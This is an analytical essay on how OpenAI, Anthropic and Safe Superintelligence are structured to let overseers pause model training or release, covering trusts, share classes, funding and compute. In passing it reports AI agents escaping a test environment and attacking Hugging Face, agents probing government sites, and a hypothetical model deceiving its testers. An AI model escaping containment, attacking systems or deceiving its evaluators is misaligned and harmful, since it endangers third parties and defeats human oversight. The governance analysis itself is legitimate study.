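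The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. All the committee's decisions count as safety and security matters, so the company's board can't avoid the mission-only rule by calling a decision commercial.

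California also obtained meetings twice a year with members of the Foundation's board and every quarter with senior people from the company. It can hire experts to examine major changes at the Foundation's expense. However, the memorandum gives the state 21 days' notice but no veto. The Foundation could give up its Class N shares, which would end most of its powers. California would probably hear of this in advance as a change of control, but it would have to persuade a court to stop it.

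OpenAI also agreed to keep publishing its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed promise but pointed out that it does not legally bind the company, because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival qualified.

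California's terms change none of the conditions that defeated the board in 2023: staff held shares, the lab depended on a computing supplier, and a rival was free to hire everyone.

### Release and training

The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It could therefore delay a release or keep a model internal indefinitely. But the terms do not expressly prevent OpenAI's staff from using a model while its release is halted, so the company could still use it to help build the next one.

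The committee's power over training is much less certain. The memorandum does not mention halting a training run or a pause, and its wording "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure intended. But the committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers company actions in that area. Starting a training run that might produce an uncontrollable model could reasonably count as such an action. The answer is probably in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to publish the resolution.

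The company's own board has firmer authority. It can stop training for safety reasons without considering shareholders' interests. If it refuses, the Foundation can replace the directors with ones who will. Replacing them would take longer than an order from the committee, and would closely resemble the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

There is no confirmed case of the committee using its power to halt a release or stop training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again within three months. OpenAI also withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and described this as its own choice, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions show that OpenAI can hold back for a time, but not whether the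 Foundation could make an unwilling company do so.

### Whether the control is real

OpenAI argues that the new structure makes its nonprofit, the Foundation, stronger. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation remained in control and now held ordinary shares worth about $130 billion. Under the old caps, it might have waited many years for a large payment, or never received one. The shares give it wealth it can use before AGI arrives, and Taylor expects that wealth to grow with the company.

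The argument is convincing about the Foundation's resources, but less convincing about its willingness to stop the company. At the October 2025 valuation, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper for each 10% fall in the share price, which gives it a financial reason to avoid a pause. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth a lot only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well.

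The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. It does give the Foundation a reason to avoid a pause, but probably a modest one if the pause is short. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. If the value stayed flat for the first two years, it would have to grow about 19% a year for the remaining 13. A pause that let rivals permanently overtake OpenAI would threaten those shares much more.

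The critics' main complaint is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counted only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the company's board. They were Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. The other nine are supposed to oversee themselves. As Foundation directors they serve only the mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders on most matters.

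Some directors have other financial interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. If a pause led OpenAI to buy fewer chips, Cerebras shareholders could lose money.

The consumer group Public Citizen went further, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control was a formality. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, but doubted that a few part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own full-time staff. Critics also objected when OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission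 statement. Fried told Gioino that this mattered little because the states' conditions still require a focus on safety.

The critics are right that the structure does little to make reluctant directors act. But it gives considerable protection to directors who do want to stop, because investors cannot easily replace them or sue them over a safety decision. The structure's value therefore depends heavily on who the 11 directors are, and they choose their own successors.

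### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that overseers like OpenAI's may do too much as well as too little, and that doing too much may harm both the investors and the mission. Most critics expect them to do too little. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in Israel, and their attempt made those sales permanent. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed Altman and lost their own seats. Murati, Sutskever and other researchers known for caring about safety eventually left, and some started competing labs.

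The later history of Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can get rid of directors it supposedly can't remove. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years and applied the limit to those already serving. This made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct, which left only Magnum's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

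OpenAI's investors would find this hard to copy. The company needs the Foundation's approval for any change to its charter or bylaws that would particularly harm the Class N shares, and shareholders have no say over who sits on the Foundation's board. A similar structure should include both protections, because a rule about who appoints directors gives little protection if the other side can rewrite the rules on who may serve.

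Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's 2025 structure leaves its directors about as free to act against investors as they were in 2023, but they don't expect the board to do so again soon. The new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and they know that staff could leave again. Rivals have also caught up, so slowing OpenAI alone would protect the public less. They also argue, more generally, that if only one or two labs have such overseers, other companies will take whatever opportunities those labs pass up.

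Two failures are a small sample, and they differ in important ways. The Ben & Jerry's directors never controlled the company's money or staff, while OpenAI's directors controlled everything and still lost. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have been safer if the board had never acted, because some of the researchers might have left anyway. The comparison is more useful as a warning about method, since in both cases the directors used a drastic power against people who could get around it and ended up with less influence than before.

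### Who could reopen the terms

Enforcement now rests mainly with the two attorneys general. They could go to court if the Foundation appointed directors who ignored the mission or if the safety committee failed to do its job. Fried and Reiter doubt that the states have the will, resources or political strength to do this effectively. However, Bracy (2026) reported in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California is also investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

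Musk's lawsuit failed, so the new structure stayed in place. The verdict did not reduce the states' powers, which come from charity law and their agreements with OpenAI.

OpenAI's planned stock-market listing is more likely to change the terms. The company filed for it confidentially in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out listing that year, citing the work needed on safety, and said he was happy to do that work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

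Listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares keep their powers however many ordinary shares the company sells. But new investors might pay less for a company whose directors must ignore their interests on safety. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI could not end its memorandum with California without the state's written consent.

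EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that weak demand led OpenAI to cut the target valuation for its current private funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The article does not attribute the cut to the Foundation's control. If investors started to demand a discount because of that control, the states would have to decide whether to soften the terms or let OpenAI raise less money.

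## Giving board seats to a trust and votes to the founders

Anthropic splits control of its board between two small groups. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders, who own only about a tenth of the shares, can elect the other three. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing cannot outvote either group.

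### How a purpose trust works

In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who must manage it for other people. A parent might leave shares to trustees to pay for a child's education. If the trustees misuse the shares, the child can take them to court.

A purpose trust serves a goal rather than a person, so it has no beneficiary who can sue to enforce it. If the goal is charitable, the state's attorney general can intervene, as with OpenAI's nonprofit. Courts traditionally refused to recognise non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody could enforce them. Delaware and some other places now allow them, and whoever sets up the trust can specify in its founding document who may enforce it.

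Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but not by the public. This is a weakness if the aim is restraint, because the people who can sue the trustees are the ones the trustees may need to restrain. Shareholders are much more likely to complain that the company stopped than that it failed to stop.

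Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company balances its public mission with its shareholders' financial interests, so a trustee who wanted a pause would have to weigh what it would cost investors. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety.

The trust owns a single share, which pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove four directors. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders, and the company must warn them before taking certain major steps. loops gives two examples from the September 2026 charter: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Starting a large training run is not among these examples.

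Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The other accounts suggest that it can do so only through the directors it elects. The trustees can't order a training run to be stopped, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can directly halt a release.

### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees fill the trust's five seats by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does little, but a trustee who pushes for an unpopular stop could also lose the seat within a year if the others disagree.

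Anthropic picked the first trustees, and its founders took part. Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Four people now sit on the trust:

- **Neil Buddy Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
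- **Richard Fontaine** runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- **Ben Bernanke** chaired the US Federal Reserve.
- **Christopher Stubbs** is a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026.

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid angering its managers. Cuéllar may not have thought this way, but a trust could remove the doubt by barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave.

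### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each can do.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
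| F | The founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four directors |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders always have 50.1% of this vote, so they win whenever they agree among themselves. Anthropic warned investors that Class A votes usually won't affect the result.

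Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If, in a dispute, whoever gives that approval refused every candidate, the trust would have three directors on a board of six and lose its majority.

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest for a founder taking a company public in recent decades. Founders with ten-vote shares, like those at Facebook and Google, lose votes when they sell, but Anthropic's founders can sell or give away nearly all their shares and keep 50.1% of the votes. Issuing new shares can't dilute that percentage either.

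This separates the founders' power from their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83, those shares are worth about $20 billion, so a pause that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder $2 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Once they have done so, the same fall would cost each of them about $400 million. That is still a large loss, but their votes would no longer depend on how many of these shares they own.

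A donor can sometimes give shares away and keep the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei votes the shares held by two charities. The 5% of the company that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund has no votes, because those shares are Class N.

### When founders disagree or leave

The founders cast their 50.1% as a block. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their share splits the same way as the public's Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of the public's votes are in favour, the proposal passes.

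This rule avoids paralysis, but it could work against restraint. The founders might disagree about a pause, and a deadlock would then leave the decision to the investors the arrangement was meant to keep out. If the aim is to protect a pause, it would be better to count a deadlocked share as a vote against any change.

The founders lose their share of the vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain at their company, so at least five would have to leave. But if only three remained and a majority of them could decide, two people would control 50.1% of the vote.

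Once the share is gone, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. The trust's rights have no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it afterwards.

### Who can end the trust's rights

A trust is only as strong as the rules for abolishing it. Anthropic's have changed considerably since 2023.

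Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust's first version as an experiment. If the trustees made bad choices, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but the company did not say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

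*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post based on charter documents obtained from Delaware, reports shareholder thresholds of 75% and 85% of the votes and a requirement that 75% of the board agree. The board requirement protects the trust more than it may seem to, because 75% of a seven-member board means six directors. If the trust had chosen four of the seven, at least three of its own choices would have to support weakening it.

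By September 2026 the charter had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. loops found that converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. But the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were unpublished, and either could have contained another way to remove the trust's powers.

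The listing added a different check. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Class E probably exists largely for this purpose, since it gives employees only a vote on a few matters.

This protects the trust from outside investors better than the first version did, because investors can no longer abolish it by gathering enough votes. It protects the trust less well from Anthropic's own managers. Many of the founders are managers, and the employees work for them. If the trustees tried to stop a training run that the founders and staff wanted, those two groups could jointly overrule them.

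How much employee support the founders need therefore matters, but a high threshold may not help much. At OpenAI in 2023, about 91% of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, enough to meet a threshold of 75% or even 85%. The letter was public, and staff may have felt pressure to sign, so a secret ballot might have gone differently.

A waiting period would probably be more useful. The OpenAI crisis lasted five days. If employees had needed to wait six months before voting to overrule the board, the directors would have had time to explain themselves, and some of the anger might have faded. But the staff could still have left in the meantime.

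Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so four directors chosen by the trust could refuse to put one forward. To overrule the trust, the founders and employees would need a right that already exists in the charter or the trust agreement.

### One decision, in both directions

Suppose Anthropic is about to train a much stronger model. The chief executive wants to go ahead, but the trustees think it is too dangerous. The table shows who would probably win at each stage, and what would happen if the two sides swapped positions. The times are rough estimates.

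| Stage | Chief executive wants to train, trustees want a stop | Chief executive wants a stop, trustees want to train |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive gives an order (same day) | Training goes ahead | Training stops |
| All four trust directors back the trustees (days) | Board orders a stop | Board orders training to resume |
| One trust seat is empty and the board ties (days) | Training goes ahead | The stop stands |
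| Trust replaces directors who disagree with it (weeks or months) | Board orders a stop | Board orders training to resume |
| Founders and employees overrule the trust (probably weeks or longer) | Training resumes | Training stops again |

If the trustees wanted a stop, they would first try to persuade the chief executive. If that failed, they would turn to their four directors, who could outvote the other three and order one. A board can meet within days, or within hours in an emergency. But directors must use their own judgment, so the trustees can't tell them how to vote. If one of the four disagreed, the stop would fail by four votes to three.

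The trustees could then remove the director who disagreed. The trust is the only holder of its class of shares, and Delaware law normally lets a sole holder act by signing a document, without a meeting, so removal could take a day. Finding a replacement would take longer, and until one joined, the board would probably be split three to three. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, removing one director would not stop training.

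A trust that might need to act quickly should therefore have replacements ready. Anthropic's trust has been slow to fill seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust with three directors on a board of six, although it had the right to elect a majority. The chief executive could therefore have broken a tie in favour of training.

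If the board ordered a stop, the chief executive would have to obey or risk dismissal. Even if dismissed, he would keep his seat on the board, because the trust can't remove directors elected by the general vote. He and the other founders could also ask employees to help overrule the trust. Many employees own shares that would lose value in a pause, and many are probably loyal to the founders, so they would be inclined to support resuming. The founders could then overturn the stop within a month or two.

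If the chief executive wants to stop a training run, he can halt it himself, and nothing more needs to happen unless someone objects. This is by far the fastest way to stop training at Anthropic. Public shareholders could sell their shares, but they could not elect a different board.

The trustees might still object to a pause. They have no shares to protect, but they might think that a careful lab should stay ahead of careless ones, or that a pause would hurt investors without making anyone safer. Their four directors could order training to resume and replace the chief executive if he refused. The directors would then have to find a successor willing to run a project the founders considered dangerous, and persuade enough researchers to continue it.

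The founders could try to overrule the trust to protect the stop. This time, loyalty might lead employees to support the founders, but the value of their shares would give them a reason to support the trustees. If enough employees refused to help the founders, the trust's directors would win.

The arrangement gives the chief executive an advantage in both cases, because his choice stands until four directors agree to change it. The trust is therefore a better safeguard against a chief executive who ignores a clear danger for months than against one who starts a risky run tomorrow. OpenAI's committee can act faster on a release because it doesn't need to go through the company's board.

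### What the designers hoped for

The case for Anthropic's trust is that the people who choose most of the directors don't become poorer when the company slows down. The trust would lose nothing because its one share has no claim on profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation loses money on paper whenever OpenAI's value falls. Anthropic's trustees may still be timid or poorly informed, but they lack one obvious reason to prefer growth.

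The founders' share of the votes protects the company from a different threat. Without it, investors could elect three directors who opposed any pause. Those directors would be a minority, but they could block a pause if a trust seat were vacant or one trust director sided with them. Investors could also use the general vote to pressure management in other ways.

The third part of the design keeps large suppliers from voting. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Both sell computing to Anthropic, so they would lose business if it trained less. Their combined 28% would give them considerable power if their shares had votes. Chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD also received Class N shares when they invested in November.

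Suppliers could still pressure Anthropic through their financing and rental contracts, although Zinner points out that having rights under these contracts doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way. During a pause, the contracts would probably matter more than the suppliers' lack of votes, because Anthropic would have to pay its computing bills no matter who elected the board.

Investors accepted all of this at little apparent cost to the company. Two days before the listing, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, and it sold them for $83. A founder-controlled company can evidently raise a great deal of money. Special voting shares are also common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But investors may have paid $83 because they thought a long pause was unlikely. If the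 founders announced one, the company might find it much harder to sell more shares.

### What the critics doubt

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds support his view, since they know about public health, national security, central banking and physics, and none built a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did build his career in AI safety, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

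Expertise in other fields could still be useful. A former central banker has experience making unpopular decisions under political pressure, and Stubbs has led large scientific projects. But the decision to stop a training run may depend on technical evidence that Anthropic's own staff produced and explained. Trustees who can't judge that evidence will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Trustees would be in a stronger position if they had their own technical staff and a right to see test results before a large run begins.

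A different concern is that almost nobody can hold the founders to account. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a few people. Neither investors nor the trust can remove the directors the founders elect. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings who sit on the board as chief executive and chair.

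The founders' voting majority also protects them whether they want to speed up or slow down. If every public shareholder became frightened of Anthropic's models and voted for a pause, the founders could defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%, and they could defeat a proposal to speed up by the same margin. Investors usually want growth, but Anthropic's business plan depends on getting AI to automate AI research. Some investors could reasonably decide that this is too risky, and they could not stop it by voting.

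Founder control therefore helps a lab hold back only if the founders want it to, and they could change their minds after investors have given up their votes. A charter could instead make it easier to stop than to race. For example, it could let the trustees directly halt a training run but not start one, and require both the founders and the trustees to agree before the run resumed. Investors would know in advance that either side could keep the lab paused, and might ask for a lower share price in return.

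## Doing without a product, or living on profits

Trusts and special shares determine who can stop a lab, but the lab still needs money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, gets all of its money from investors and has no customers to please. A lab can instead earn enough from customers that it no longer needs to raise money from investors. Anthropic came close to covering its costs in the third quarter of 2026.

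### One product, at the end

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. Until it built one, it would have no product cycles, and its safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

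Suppose two labs each find in March that their new model sometimes deceives its testers, and that the problem will take six months to fix. One lab has promised the model to customers for April. If it waits, it has to explain the delay and may lose some customers to a rival. The other lab has no customers and no launch date, so it can fix the problem without losing sales.

Sutskever made a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that labs in the market have to join a "rat race", which exposes them to difficult trade-offs. He also argued that having no product makes a lab cheaper to run. A lab with customers needs chips to serve them, a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and researchers to work on product features. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals, but he thought the gap in money left for research was a lot smaller.

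Patel pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that bigger labs spread their computing over many more projects, and that SSI had enough to show whether its ideas worked. If he is right, a lab can do a lot of research before it needs funding that comes with large compute commitments.

None of this commits SSI to going slowly. Its founding statement also says that it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Having no product removes one reason to hurry, but the founders still decide how fast to go.

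### Three funding rounds and about 50 people

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

SSI's *Updates* (2025) lists the first round's investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports that Greenoaks led the second round with $500 million, and that even investors had seen little of SSI's research. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Nvidia also invested. The $5 billion figure comes from a person who described the Nvidia deal to Reuters reporter Deepa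 Seetharaman.

The three rounds add up to $8 billion. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* gives a higher total, with about $7 billion raised before Nvidia's investment. That conflicts with Sutskever's figure of $3 billion in November 2025, unless SSI later raised another $4 billion without announcing it.

SSI employs about 50 people, so its payroll is small, but each departure matters more. In mid-2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. SSI turned it down, and Meta instead hired Gross and his investment partner, Nat Friedman. Gross left SSI on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

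At the April 2025 valuation, a sale would have given SSI's first investors about six times their money in less than a year. Few start-ups show the independence that SSI did in refusing to sell. But SSI doesn't explain in its founding statement or updates who elects its directors, so it is unclear whether Sutskever could have refused if the investors had wanted to sell.

### Nothing released so far

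SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

There were rumours of a launch in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, expected its first model within days. No model appeared, and rumours in October also came to nothing. Globes also reported, without naming a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

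Outsiders can't tell whether SSI's more than two years without a release reflect restraint. SSI may have had a model it could have sold and kept it internal, or it may have had nothing worth selling. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) forecasts a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028. SSI's record does show that investors will fund a lab for at least two years without a product if they trust its founder enough.

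### What the investors are waiting for

Investors in a lab with no revenue make money only if the lab eventually succeeds, or if someone buys the company or their shares before then. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself".

This makes the investors' return sensitive to delay. Suppose an investor thinks that SSI has a one in ten chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. A $32 billion valuation then makes sense only if success would make the company worth at least $320 billion. If the investor wants a return of 20% a year, a two-year pause cuts the company's value today by about 31%, to $22 billion, even if its chance of success stays the same.

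If rivals keep training during the pause, the lab's chances of success probably fall too. A drop from one in ten to one in twenty would halve the value again, to $11 billion. An investor in a no-product lab might therefore tolerate a coordinated pause but strongly oppose a unilateral one.

Once investors have paid, they influence a lab mainly when it needs more money, apart from any votes they hold. SSI went seven months between its first two rounds and 15 months between the second and third. Between rounds it didn't have to persuade anyone new, whereas a lab that sells a product has to satisfy its customers every month.

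How long a lab can go between rounds depends mostly on how much computing it uses.

### Ten times the computing

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its newest chips, after getting "rare access" to the lab's research. SSI said that the money would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports SSI's explanation that its research had become "worth scaling".

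SSI doesn't publish its spending, so the spending figures in this example are assumptions. Before the deal, SSI pays $40 million a month for computing and $10 million a month for everything else, and it has $2 billion left of the $3 billion it had raised. Nvidia then adds $5 billion, and the computing bill rises tenfold.

| | Before the deal | After, at ten times the computing | After, if it can return to the old level |
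|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Computing, per month | $40 million | $400 million | $40 million |
| Other costs, per month | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Runway | 40 months | 17 months | 140 months |

SSI would have more than three times as much cash but less than half the runway. If the bill rose steadily over the first year instead of all at once, the money would last about 22 months. Newer chips also provide more computing per dollar, so ten times the computing may cost less than ten times as much. On these assumptions, the deal lengthens SSI's runway only if its computing bill rises less than about fourfold.

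The last column shows how much SSI's runway depends on the contract. The $7 billion would last more than 11 years if SSI could give back the extra chips when it paused, but 17 months if it had to keep paying for them. Neither company has published the terms.

Nvidia also stands to gain from SSI's growth both as a shareholder and as the seller of the chips the lab will use. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying processors. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) warns that in such arrangements, if one company gets into trouble, so does the other. A pause at SSI could reduce both the value of Nvidia's stake in the lab and its chip sales.

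SSI has some bargaining power. It had mainly used Google's chips until then, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is also an investor. If one supplier pressed it to keep training, it might be able to turn to the other. But both sell computing, so neither would gain from a pause.

The protection is weakest when a lab most needs it. Early research is cheap, so a small team can pause for months without using much of its cash, but that research is also less likely to produce a dangerous model. By the time the lab is training a much more powerful model, its computing bill is far larger and it will soon need to raise more money. If SSI wants to be able to pause at that stage, it needs to work out before it scales up how it would pay for the pause.

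### Whether to go straight there

Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever said "Maybe." He liked being free of daily market competition, but gave two reasons the plan might change.

The first reason, which he called pragmatic, was that superintelligence might take a long time. He didn't elaborate, but a longer wait would presumably require raising more money, and selling a product is one way to reduce that need. Reflection AI, another start-up that set out to build superintelligence without selling products first, has since made deals with governments, according to FutureSearch.

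His other reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. An essay about what AI will do is much less persuasive than an AI doing it. Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might change SSI's plans. He also expected a gradual release even if SSI went straight to superintelligence.

Patel added a safety argument. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. A lab that releases nothing learns much less about its models' faults. Its staff can test a model, but 50 people will miss problems that millions of users would find.

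This is a serious objection to the no-product route as a safety measure. The lab avoids pressure to release a flawed model early, but its first public model may be much more powerful than any it has tested outside the company. The lab could reduce this risk by giving outside testers access to its unreleased models. Such testing would bring in no revenue, so it needn't create the commercial pressure SSI wants to avoid.

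### The case for profits

A lab that makes a profit can pay its own bills. Investors may dislike a pause, but they can't stop it by refusing to buy new shares, because the lab isn't selling any. A profitable OpenAI could have turned down SoftBank's terms in 2025 and kept its cap on investors' returns.

A lab that depends on outside money also takes on backers who want it to grow. In July 2026, Axios reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a data centre for OpenAI and a separate plan to finance $350 billion of chip purchases. Nvidia could consider this because it is very profitable and OpenAI was losing money. A lab with profits like Nvidia's could build its own data centres and leave them half empty without answering to a guarantor.

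The argument is strongest for a pause, because a lab spends much of its money developing its next model. Selling its current models may be very profitable even if the company as a whole barely breaks even. For example, a lab with $60 billion of annual revenue might spend $15 billion on computing for customers, $30 billion on computing for research and $10 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion.

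| $ billion a year | Before a pause | Pause, sales hold | Pause, sales halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Computing for customers | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left before research computing | 35 | 35 | 12.5 |
| Profit if it still pays for research computing | 5 | 5 | −17.5 |
| Profit if it can cancel research computing | – | 35 | 12.5 |

If the lab can cancel its research computing, its profit rises sevenfold while sales hold. Even after losing half its sales, it earns more than it did before the pause. It could stay paused for years without raising money and put some of the profit into safety research. SSI can't do this, because every month of a pause uses up cash it can't replace.

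The split in the example is close to Anthropic's, but Anthropic's long contracts prevent it from simply cancelling its research computing.

### How profits create new pressure

Those contracts are the main objection to the argument for profits. In the example, a lab that cannot cut its spending on research computing loses $17.5 billion a year once sales halve. It would then have to use its savings or go back to investors, who would see a shrinking company.

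Profits also tend to lead to larger commitments. A lab that earned $5 billion this year can borrow more easily and sign for more chips, which it will need if it expects to keep growing. Anthropic has already committed to much larger bills from late 2027, so covering its costs now wouldn't mean it could cover them then. To stay independent, a profitable lab has to turn down some computing it could afford if everything went well, and so accept slower growth long before it has any reason to pause.

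A lab that lives on profits has to satisfy customers instead of investors. Businesses that build their own products on a model want it to improve, and many can switch to a rival within days. More of the lab's staff work on sales and products, and their jobs depend on the next release. Managers may come to see a delay mainly as a commercial problem, even if nobody outside is threatening them. Sutskever wanted to avoid this "rat race".

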